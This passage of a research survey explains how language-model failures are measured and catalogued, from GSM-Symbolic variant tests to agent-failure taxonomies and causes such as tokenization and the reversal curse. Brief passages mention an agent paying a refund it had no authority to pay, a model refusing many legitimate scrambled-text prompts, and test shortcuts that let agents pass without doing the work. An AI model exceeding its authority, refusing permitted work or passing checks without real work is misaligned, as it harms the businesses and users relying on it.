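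Telling a model to reason for longer had a different effect. It improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all groups of questions. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Two other model families mostly showed the same pattern. The team also trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step method for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance.

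The dispute over simple failures is mostly about easy questions, where the larger models' remaining errors repeated more. This gives some support for treating such failures as defects that developers can find and reproduce. Combining several attempts can help more on hard questions. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers on GPQA, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias did not change. An agent can't average its attempts once it has deleted a file or sent an email.

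### Objections to the incoherence measure

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that incoherence is a ratio, so a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost perfectly incoherent even though it hardly ever goes wrong. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. Sohl-Dickstein replied that having so little bias does seem much better, and that simple definitions and measured trends predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do.

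The objection is right that incoherence does not measure reliability. If a model solves every task with the same probability p, its incoherence under right-or-wrong scoring is exactly p. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore raises incoherence by the same amount, even though variance falls from 0.09 to about 0.01. This could explain some of the rise in incoherence in larger models. It can't easily explain the rise with reasoning length, because accuracy was lower on the questions with long reasoning, and lower accuracy by itself would reduce incoherence.

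*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments are compatible with other conclusions, and mainly criticizes the sorting of questions by reasoning length. The comparison within each question partly answers that criticism. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but objects that the measure combines failures with different causes and fixes. A developer therefore cannot tell from high variance alone what to change.

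### Systematicity in cognitive science

Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether success on one task should carry over to close variants of it. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used the word "systematicity" for a property of human thought. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat also seems able to think that the cat chased the dog, which has the same parts in a different arrangement.

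Critics of language models mean nearly the opposite by a systematic failure. In their sense, a systematic mind rarely solves a task and then fails on a rearrangement of it, and they say that language models lack this property.

Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by saying that the mind works with symbols that combine according to rules, as words do in a sentence. A mind that has the symbols for "dog", "cat" and "chased", and a rule for combining them, can think both that the dog chased the cat and that the cat chased the dog. They were arguing against connectionism, the view that networks of simple connected units explain how the mind works. Such networks are the ancestors of today's language models. One could build a network that represents the dog chasing the cat but not the reverse, so saying that the mind is a network does not explain why it is systematic. *Systematicity redux*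 describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists. If they can't explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate. If they explain it by building a system of symbols out of a network, they have not offered an alternative to symbols.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the argument wrongly assumes that connectionists reject structured representations, when many had already built networks with them. Other researchers designed networks to meet the challenge. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several of these networks and says it was generally unclear whether they succeeded.

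In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni studied the question with an experiment called SCAN. A network had to translate commands into actions, so that "jump twice" became two jumps. Networks trained on a random selection of the commands got more than 99% of the others right. When the training data had "jump" only on its own, and other verbs in many combinations, the networks could translate "walk twice" but got only about 1% of the new "jump" commands right.

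Later results were much better. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a network on a long series of small artificial tasks in which the words kept changing meaning, so it had to practise combining words it had just learned. It got more than 99% of the "jump" commands right, but still failed when the correct output was longer than any in its training. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues had found that a descendant of GPT-3 got at least 99% on SCAN, including the longer commands, when the prompt showed it how to split a command into parts, compared with 16% with ordinary step-by-step prompting.

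These results show that the 2018 failure was not a permanent limit of neural networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted systematicity to follow from how a mind is built, but these networks needed the right training or prompt, so the results don't fully answer them. For someone deciding whether to rely on a model, how often the skill carries over matters more than why.

### GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) measured this for school mathematics. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of word problems that need only basic arithmetic, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 variants. They also made harder questions by adding clauses, and created a set called GSM-NoOp by adding a statement to each question that sounds relevant but doesn't affect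 the answer.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (Microsoft) | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemma2-9b-it (Google) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct (Meta) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

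Changing only the names in the questions affected scores less than changing the numbers. Adding irrelevant statements lowered scores the most. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini and a Llama model subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data rather than reason logically.

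### The statistical criticism

Desi Ivanova and colleagues reanalysed the published scores in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR). With only 100 original questions, a score of 88% is compatible with a true rate between about 80% and 93%. When they tested each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the questions with new names and numbers, and one did significantly better. They found weak evidence of a decline across all the models together.

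They also found that the new numbers could be larger than the old ones. One original question had 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. They estimated that these ranges would cut the chance that Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini got all the sums right from 86.6% to 82.1%. That 4.5-point fall is about three-quarters the size of the 5.9-point drop in its score across the whole test, although the estimate comes from a single template. The drop on GSM-NoOp remained after their analysis and was significant for every model.

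Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. They argued that someone who understands a question should not get it right only with some probability, and that someone who solves the original should solve every version in which only the names differ, which Gemma2-9b did not do.

Their reply identifies the right thing to measure, but the average scores at the centre of the dispute don't measure it. The imaginary model that fails one version of every task would score about 90% on both the originals and the variants, so its average wouldn't drop. A drop in the average is a sign of contamination or harder variants. To find failures on close variants, researchers have to count the original questions a model solves but then fails after a small change. That count can be high even when the average stays the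 same.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows for differences in difficulty between templates. Eight models showed a significant change, and allowing for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of them. The remaining evidence suggested that the causes differed between models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic, and another small model's drop disappeared when it was prompted to list the known quantities first. Just two models showed a change that Długosz and colleagues could explain only by patterns learned in training. The study corrects the 2024 findings, but it does not describe current models, because all the models it tested are old and small.

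### Variant tests on newer models

Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive Anthropic model from 2025, on 1,000 pairs of original and changed questions. Its accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the changed versions. The model went from right to wrong on 18 pairs and from wrong to right on five, so after small changes it failed fewer than 2% of the questions it had originally solved. The model failed one problem every time, whether it reasoned in words or wrote code, giving about 162 when the answer key had 342. This could be a repeatable misunderstanding, though a badly worded question or a wrong key would produce the same result.

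*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports that the irrelevant statements have also lost most of their effect, based on a March 2026 test of GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original GSM-NoOp questions were never released, so Opus wrote 945 new ones. On the full set, the models' scores fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then removed every question whose added statement might reasonably affect the answer, such as a note that three of a player's baskets were later ruled to be worth fewer points. On the remaining 117 questions, scores fell by at most two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

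This suggests that many of the apparent failures were reasonable readings of unclear questions. But the judge was a language model too, and it may have removed statements that confuse language models but not people. Ambiguity also doesn't explain every error from 2024. For example, when one question asked what Liam should pay now and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, o1-preview used last year's prices.

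Some models still struggle with harder variants. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of each word or weaving two problems together. They always gave the model the rule for decoding the text. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly coped. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, and open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. These losses reflect several weaknesses, since a model had to decode the text as well as solve the problem, and running out of space for its answer counted as a failure.

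The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of leading models losing accuracy on rewritten olympiad-style problems. These show that such failures still happen on hard mathematics, but not how common they are. Measuring that requires a rule for what counts as a failure on a variant, which *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) provides. It takes problems that a model always solves and rewrites them in up to seven ways, such as rewording them, adding typos or inserting a distraction. It calls the model's success "robust" if accuracy falls by at most ten percentage points on every kind of rewrite, and "spurious" if accuracy falls by 25 points or more on any of them.

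A rule based on the worst result needs many runs to distinguish random errors from sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model fails at random one time in ten, whatever the wording, but happens to pass every run of the original problem. If it is then run eight times on each of seven kinds of rewrite, it has about a 76% chance of failing at least two of the eight runs for at least one kind, which is enough for the label "spurious".

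## How failures are catalogued

To find out whether failures have anything in common, researchers collect many of them and sort them into failure modes. The simplest catalogues are lists that one or two people make by hand, such as Marcus and Davis's 2020 list for GPT-3, with headings like physical and social reasoning, or Ali Borji's 2023 archive of ChatGPT's failures. The person who makes the list usually picks the examples, invents the headings and decides what goes where. Such a list helps researchers decide what to test next. According to Song, Han and Goodman's 2026 survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, someone usually finds a glaring failure with a simple test, and larger studies then check how general it is.

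### Tests organised by skill

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced a more orderly method called CheckList. The tester draws a grid in which each row is a skill, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. Each column is a type of test:

- simple cases with known answers
- changes that should leave the answer alone, such as swapping one city for another
- changes that should push the answer in a known direction, such as adding "You are lame." to a complaint

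The tester fills the cells with sentences made from templates and gets a failure rate for each test. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on programs that judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Google's commercial program failed 76.4% of one set of negation tests and 20.8% of tests in which only a place name changed. Unlike a list of bad examples, these rates take successes into account. However, they were measured on template sentences and may differ a lot from the failure rate on customers' own messages.

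A row of the grid can mix failures with different causes. RoBERTa, an open language model from 2019, had very different results on four tests of negation:

| Example | Right answer | Share of such sentences RoBERTa got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | positive or neutral | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | positive or neutral | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | negative | 30.2% |
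| "This aircraft is not private." | neutral | 95.4% |

RoBERTa also misclassified 81.8% of neutral sentences that contained no negation, such as "The company is Australian." It was trained for this task on film reviews labelled only positive or negative, so its errors in the last row probably came mainly from the sentences being neutral. More training examples with the word "not" would have done little to fix them.

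The number of failures in a catalogue also depends on how well people search for them. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. A team responsible for a commercial program had already tested it extensively, but still found new bugs when they used CheckList.

### Surveys of published failures

Song and colleagues sort failures reported by other researchers by type of reasoning and type of failure. The reasoning can be informal (everyday judgment), formal (logic, mathematics and code) or embodied (about the physical world). There are also three types of failure. A fundamental failure usually comes from the way language models are built, and it appears across many tasks. An application-specific limitation is poor performance in one area where people expect competence. A robustness failure is a change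 in the answer after a minor change to the task.

| | Fundamental | Application-specific | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal | Missing that a letter repeats the one two places before it | Predicting that a shopper will report mouldy crisps in a can she hasn't opened | Giving a different moral judgment when someone rewords the question |
| Formal | Naming Tom Cruise's mother, but not her son | Trying to solve a word problem that has no solution | Getting a sum wrong after someone adds an irrelevant statement |
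| Embodied | Misjudging the size or weight of ordinary objects | Planning a robot action that is physically impossible | Producing a different robot plan when someone rewords the instruction |

Song and colleagues call a failure fundamental if it is widespread and if research traces it to the design or training of language models. Their best-supported example is the "reversal curse". GPT-4 correctly answered that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked who her son is, it replied that it did not have that information. Models like GPT-4 learn only to continue a text, so a sentence that starts with Cruise and ends with his mother trains them to get from his name to hers, but not from hers to his. BERT, an older model, learns to fill gaps using the text on both sides and does not have the problem. This is good evidence that training in one direction causes the failure.

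Developers may be able to repair even a "fundamental" failure without replacing the whole approach. For the reversal curse, researchers have proposed training on reordered sentences, which leaves the model's design unchanged. Song and colleagues trace another fundamental failure, models' human-like biases, partly to the models' design, but also to the text they learn from and the people who rate their answers during training, both of which developers can change.

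The boundary between the classes is also unclear. Song and colleagues describe errors about what a robot can do with an object as "fundamental shortcomings" in one passage and list them among application-specific limitations in another. Much of their evidence comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. They say newer models solve many standard tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, though small changes to the tests still cause errors. They recommend keeping the hard old cases in a permanent benchmark and running every new model on it. That would show which of the failures they call fundamental persist.

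A survey also inherits the judgments of the studies it covers. In one example, a friend jokingly blames Peter for their group's losses at video games, and the model had to choose Peter's most effective reply. The model chose an apology and a promise to improve. The answer key's choice was "Well, you're not exactly a pro either", so the survey counts the apology as a failure of emotional understanding, though many people would probably have chosen it too.

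Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, also draws on the literature but sorts fifteen failure modes by where they arise in a working product. Five are reasoning failures, which arise inside the model even when the prompt is good. Another five concern the input, such as an ambiguous request or a conversation too long for the model to take in. The last five arise in the surrounding system, for example when the model calls a tool that doesn't exist. Vinay concludes that these are failures of systems and not of models, but choosing to catalogue failures in systems built on language models made that conclusion likely.

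### Transcripts of failed runs

Surveys depend on what researchers have chosen to publish. In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues instead developed categories of failure by reading 150 transcripts from systems in which several language-model agents divide up a task, such as fixing a bug. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results.

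To test whether other people could apply the categories, three annotators labelled 15 transcripts independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so it is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.88 means the annotators agreed 94% of the time. This is high, though 15 transcripts are a small sample for 14 modes, and some modes may have rarely appeared. Agreement also shows only that the definitions are clear, and doesn't establish what caused the failures.

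One of the transcripts shows how a failure's label can leave out the first mistake. The agents had to find a missing quiz score, given eight other scores and a mean of 70. They counted ten quizzes instead of nine and answered 130 instead of 60. Song and colleagues use this case to illustrate poor verification, because the agents never checked the result. But the error began with a miscount, and elsewhere in the same survey they classify counting errors as a fundamental failure.

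Later work applied MAST to newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compares failed and successful runs, and finds the mode "incorrect verification" in both:

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

The behaviour is more common in failed runs, so it may well contribute to failure. But half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contain it, so someone who read only the failed runs would overestimate how much it matters. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has this limitation because its taxonomy of how agents miscommunicate is based only on incorrect runs. The taxonomy allows several labels for one failure, on the grounds that causes often interact.

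Some new failures don't fit existing schemes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tries to classify three failures of agent teams using the MAST taxonomy. Two fit well, but the third, in which the agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates, matches no single failure mode.

Catalogues also group the same modes differently. MAST puts an agent's failure to ask for clarification under agents working at cross purposes, while Vinay puts it under problems with the input. Vinay took several modes from earlier work on multi-agent systems, so the overlap between the two catalogues does not independently confirm that these modes are the natural way to divide up failures.

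### Automated search

Programs can now look for new failures as well as sort them. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for chat models. The program starts from benchmark questions and has a language model write new ones, either on fresh topics or as small changes to an earlier question. This model works out the right answers using web searches and code. The program then searches more in areas where the tested model has made errors.

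Each new question cost less than ten cents. Depending on the starting benchmark, 36% to 46% of them produced an error in DeepSeek-V3.2, so finding an error cost less than 30 cents. The program also found more kinds of failure than the existing benchmarks did. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it found 11 groups of failures, compared with two from the benchmarks. But across five models, 32% to 51% of the failures did not fit into any group.

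Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, extended the method to agents and added a test of each proposed explanation. It works as follows:

1. A language model takes a benchmark task that the agent has failed and builds a new version, with working files, a program that marks the result, and a reference solution.
2. The system rejects the test unless the reference solution passes and doing nothing fails. A reviewer, which is the same language model in a separate session, then looks for shortcuts, missing rules and leaked answers.
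3. The agent attempts the test. If it fails, a language model reads the transcript and proposes what went wrong, what triggered it and what would have corrected it.
4. The system builds "sibling" tasks that keep the trigger but change details such as the subject, the data or the file format. The same agent attempts these, and a language model judges whether the same error occurs.
5. The system groups failures with similar causes and writes a description of each group. The description has to fit every failure in the group and exclude the most similar failures outside it.

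The search covered 22 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. It produced 1,244 failures and 536 descriptions of how agents fail, such as planning a necessary action and never carrying it out.

Many of the tests were faulty at first. In 1,451 rounds of building, the automatic check rejected 349 tests, and the reviewer rejected 638 of the remaining 1,102. The most common fault was a shortcut that let the agent pass without doing the intended work, which would hide failures. Other faults would have produced false failures. In 255 rounds the marking program enforced a requirement that was not in the instructions, and in 220 the instructions left out a rule that the agent needed.

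Of the 119 proposed explanations that reached the sibling stage, 94 had at least three sibling tasks. The error never recurred in 48 of those 94 cases, and it recurred in at least two-thirds of the siblings in only 20. Most explanations that sounded plausible for one failure therefore did not describe a habit that the agent showed elsewhere. This supports treating many failures as separate, but some of the 48 may be real weaknesses that appear only occasionally. An error that occurs in one attempt out of ten has a 39% chance of not appearing in nine attempts, three at each of three siblings.

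### Incident databases

All these methods study failures in tests. Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, instead collect reports, mostly from the news, of AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. Pan and colleagues discuss such cases. A report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government contained nonexistent references and an invented court quotation, apparently generated by AI. In another case, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares.

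Incident reports show how failures harmed people and how an error got past the staff who might have caught it. They leave out failures that nobody noticed or that someone corrected in time, and they rarely record how often people used the system without trouble. Pan and colleagues therefore use the reports to list causes, not to calculate failure rates.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to list possible failures before they happen. People who know a system go through it part by part and write down how each part could fail, the causes and effects of that failure, how anyone would notice it, and what would prevent it or limit the damage.

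Suppose a shop lets a customer-service agent pay refunds within 30 days of purchase. One failure mode would be paying a refund after the deadline. The cause might be that the agent miscounts the days, and the effect would be that the shop loses money. Staff could detect the failure by comparing the purchase and refund dates. As a control, ordinary software could count the days and block late refunds.

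Pan and colleagues adapt this method to AI in a table of failure modes and their causes. It lists twelve modes, including unsafe actions, unsound reasoning, and outdated or poisoned memory, along with controls and the signs that would reveal each mode. They assign each mode to one or more of four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop, the agent's conduct, and the network of agents and people around it. The table omits effects, which depend on the product, so a company that uses it has to add them. The list helps engineers decide what to guard against, but it includes only failures that someone has thought of.

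### One refund under three schemes

Suppose a customer buys a coat from this shop on 2 March and asks for a refund on 10 April. That is 39 days later, but the agent counts 29 and pays. The failure falls into a different class in each of three catalogues:

| Scheme | Class | Natural repair |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Fundamental failure of formal reasoning, because the agent got the arithmetic wrong | Train the model on step-by-step arithmetic or give it a calculator |
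| Vinay | System and operational failure, because the payment broke a business rule | Make the payment software check the rule |
| Pan and colleagues | Failure of agentic conduct, because the agent took an action it had no authority to take | Require approval before the agent can pay |

None of these is wrong. Even within one scheme, the refund could fit more than one category. For example, it also fits Vinay's reasoning group, which includes failure to follow task constraints. Pan and colleagues expect overlap and say that a serious incident can involve all four levels.

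The choice of scheme affects what the refund seems to show about language models. Under Song and colleagues' scheme, it is another case of a fundamental weakness, which seems to support the systematic-gap view. Under the other two, the shop gave an agent access to payments without a check, which it can fix in an afternoon without changing the model. The failure is the same under all three schemes, so its class cannot be evidence for either view.

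### How many categories, and how many failures

The number of failure modes in a catalogue depends on how finely someone sorts the failures. Huang and colleagues compared the groups from ProbeAgent with a fixed list of eight categories, using the same 961 failures. One of the eight, "incomplete work", contained 264 failures, which ProbeAgent divided among 163 groups. An agent that stops before saving its report and an agent that only makes plans both leave work incomplete, but they need different repairs.

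The finer method's results also depend on its settings. It normally requires members of a group to resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders, and with this rule it divided the 961 failures into 505 groups. When Huang and colleagues removed the rule, the number fell to 23, and one group contained 650 failures. Supporters of the piecemeal view could cite the 505 groups, while supporters of the systematic-gap view could use the same data to cite the group of 650.

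Some evidence favors the finer sorting. The system assigned new failures to groups by their descriptions, and a language model checked each new failure against a member of its group. The model confirmed 91.8% of the assignments with the rule and 78.0% without it. But it had also helped form the groups, and it compared only written explanations of the failures, which may be similar even when the failures have different causes inside the model that failed.

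The number of failures collected from an agent is also a poor guide to how often it fails. Huang and colleagues found 105 failures in Claude Sonnet 5 when it ran in one agent program and none when it ran in another. They warn that such counts partly reflect how far each search got. They also ran agents on the same five test environments, with 18 trials each. Kimi K3 had the lowest failure rate in these trials, 22.2%, although the search had collected 87 failures from it, more than from 17 of the other 21 agents.

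## Whether many failures share a few causes

A catalogue can group failures that have different causes, and a single cause can produce failures that look nothing alike. Researchers also tend to identify causes after the failures are known. For some of the failures they call fundamental, such as losing track of information and sticking to old habits, Song and colleagues list three explanations that studies have proposed: the way a model spreads its attention over a complex task, training on next-token prediction, and learning from text alone without a body. All three fit failures that people already knew about.

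A proposed common cause is more credible if it predicts failures nobody has looked for yet, and if removing it makes those failures go away together. Failures it doesn't explain should remain. If they go away too, the model may have improved at nearly everything, which doesn't point to any one cause. Failures can also go away because their cause was bypassed rather than removed, as when someone gets a long sum right by writing it on paper, without having improved their memory.

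Researchers have proposed at least five causes that can be tested in this way. Gary Marcus has proposed a broader one that might cover most of them.

### Letters hidden inside tokens

Language models receive text as tokens rather than letters. GPT-4's software splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model gets a list of numbers for each. Adding a capital letter, a space or a bracket can change the split. Rabe, Clymo and Dong counted 22 different tokens in a short list of such variants (*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, 2026). The model has to learn from its training data how each token is spelled.

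If models miscount letters because tokens hide them, they should also do badly on other tasks about letters, and worse when a token hides more letters. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested seven models, up to GPT-4o, on words and other strings of four to ten characters. The easiest of the four tasks was counting a given letter, as in the famous question about the Rs in "strawberry". The models' average accuracy was 77% on this task, 48% on counting the different letters in a string, 44% on giving the position of a letter's first occurrence, and 32% on giving the position of its last.

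The prediction about longer tokens held only for locating letters. Models were less accurate when the letter was inside a longer token, with an average correlation of −0.23 for first occurrences and −0.15 for last ones. A correlation of 0 would mean no relation, and −1 a perfect inverse one. In the letter-counting task, the number of tokens in a word was almost unrelated to accuracy (−0.05). The true count (−0.31) and the length of the word (−0.21) had stronger correlations. However, these correlations only compare words with each other, so they can't show whether tokens make counting harder by the same amount for every word.

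Models learn a good deal of spelling. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that LLaMA3-8B, a small model from Meta, spelled out 94% of single tokens perfectly, and another model of similar size 59%.

Rabe and colleagues came closest to removing the cause. They trained pairs of small models on the same data in the same order, and gave one model in each pair the spelling of every token along with the token itself. The largest pair, with just under a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), had these results:

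| Task | Tokens only | Tokens with spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Spell a word backwards | 0% | 0% |

The counting score more than doubled, which is good evidence that hidden letters cause some of the errors. But the model with the spellings still got almost three-quarters of the counts wrong, and when asked to reverse a word it usually wrote the word forwards. A separate difficulty is that these tasks also require the model to work through the letters in order. Larger models might make better use of the spellings.

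Reasoning models often avoid the problem by writing the letters out. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three every time. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. A model that can run code can also count the letters with a program. Rabe and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that many models had improved on the original strawberry question, but that recent models still made mistakes on small variants of it.

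### Rare answers and rare tasks

A model trained to predict the next token learns to favour text that is common in its training data. This usually helps, just as knowing English helps someone read a smudged word. But it can cause errors when a task's only right answer is an unusual piece of text.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) drew three predictions from this in *Embers of Autoregression*. (Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it.) Models should be less accurate when the task is rare, when the right answer is improbable text, and when the input is improbable text. These effects should appear even on tasks where the answer doesn't depend on probability, such as decoding a simple cipher.

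They then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found all three effects. GPT-4's results included:

| Task | What varied | Common or probable case | Rare or improbable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | How common the version of Pig Latin is | 42% | 23% |
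| Encode a sentence in a cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13. With a shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

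This explanation does very well on the first part of the test, since few people would have thought to compare shifts of 12 and 13 without it. McCoy and colleagues list eight further effects that they think the approach helps to explain, including sensitivity to wording, social biases and trouble with tokens. The evidence for these is weaker, because much of it comes from a review of earlier research. They also trace some of these eight to the training text or the design of the network, so the eleven effects do not all share one cause.

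OpenAI's o1-preview allowed a partial test of removing the cause, because OpenAI had trained it to reason as well as to predict text. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that it did almost as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. It correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. But its accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was, ranging on the cipher task from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

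The difference between common and rare tasks reappeared when the tasks were harder. For example, when o1-preview had to sort words that all began with the letter "i", it did better in alphabetical order than in reverse order. On some rare tasks, it reasoned for much longer to reach the same accuracy as on common ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest using code for such tasks, since a program can decode a cipher that shifts letters by 12 as easily as one that shifts them by 13.

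Later research shows that the effect of rarity depends on how researchers measure it. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) replaced common words with rare ones in tests of English grammar. When six models judged passive sentences by answering yes or no, their average accuracy fell from 91.4% with common words to 76.2% with the rarest. For sentences like "Anna broke the cup", yes-or-no accuracy fell from 93.1% to 83.9%. But when the researchers instead compared the probabilities that models gave to a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, accuracy on this type barely changed, from 73.8% to 74.1%. Rare words may therefore have made the models worse at answering direct questions without weakening their knowledge of the grammar.

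Models don't simply prefer common words, either. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one thing from each of many categories. The most popular answer was also the most common word among the answers in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it was only four of the 828 vegetable answers. When the models could choose any English word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". These questions have no right answer, so the results don't contradict McCoy and colleagues. But they do show that predicting a model's errors requires knowing how probable an answer is in its context, not just how common the word is.

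### Facts learned in one direction

GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but, when given her name, could not name her son. Lukas Berglund and colleagues described this kind of failure, called the reversal curse, in 2023. If training in one direction causes it, models should have the same trouble with any fact that the training text gives in only one order, and changing the direction of training should help with all such facts at once.

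The second prediction has held up. Masked diffusion models learn by filling in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) examines why they have less trouble with reversed facts. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only the training data of an ordinary left-to-right model. A model with a billion parameters went from answering almost no reversed questions correctly to answering 50% of them. They also proved that a simple one-layer network can learn reversed facts from such data. These results contradict earlier researchers, who had often described the failure as an inherent limit of left-to-right models.

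Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two kinds of training that reduce the reversal curse. Both worked only when the training made the model predict the first-named item as well as the second. In the models' internal states, the researchers found little sign of a single fact that the model could use in both directions. The models seemed to store "A is B" and "B is A" as separate entries. The training therefore fixes many failures without giving the model the general ability that people expected, which was to learn a fact in one direction and use it in both.

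The models in these experiments were much smaller than the leading ones. Web pages usually state facts about famous people and places in both directions, so the failure should mostly affect obscure facts. A model with a search tool can avoid it by looking up the mother's name and reading who her son is.

### Cues that work only in the training data

In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues used the term "shortcut learning" for when a network learns a rule that works on its training data and on similar tests but not on other data. For example, a program that recognises cows by the grass around them will do well on most photographs but miss a cow on a beach.

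For a language model, the wording of a well-known puzzle can be such a cue. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants that look much like the originals but have different answers. The best model got nearly all the originals right but did much worse on the variants. Most of the errors were either stock solutions that didn't fit the changed puzzle or needlessly elaborate solutions. The stock solutions are good evidence for a shortcut, because a model that was merely confused would be unlikely to give the old solution so often. Prompts that told the models to think in a structured way helped, but the models still did worse on the variants than on the originals.

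*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports a similar gap: models averaged 96% on standard probability exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones. Models that reasoned before answering generally did better on the counterintuitive questions. Many of these questions needed only elementary methods, but they were still hard, because questions that go against intuition mislead people too. That difficulty might explain the gap even if the models weren't relying on a shortcut.

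*Beyond Memorization* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of a familiar story from the effect of difficult reasoning. It sets the same logic puzzles in famous stories, such as the one about islanders who must work out their own eye colour, and in newly invented ones, such as a safety inspection or a singing contest. It varies the difficulty separately. A model that relies on recognising the story should do worse on the new stories even when the logic is the same.

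Without a design like this, researchers can too easily blame shortcuts, because almost any error on a variant looks like one afterwards. To support that explanation, they need to name the cue and predict the wrong answer before running the test.

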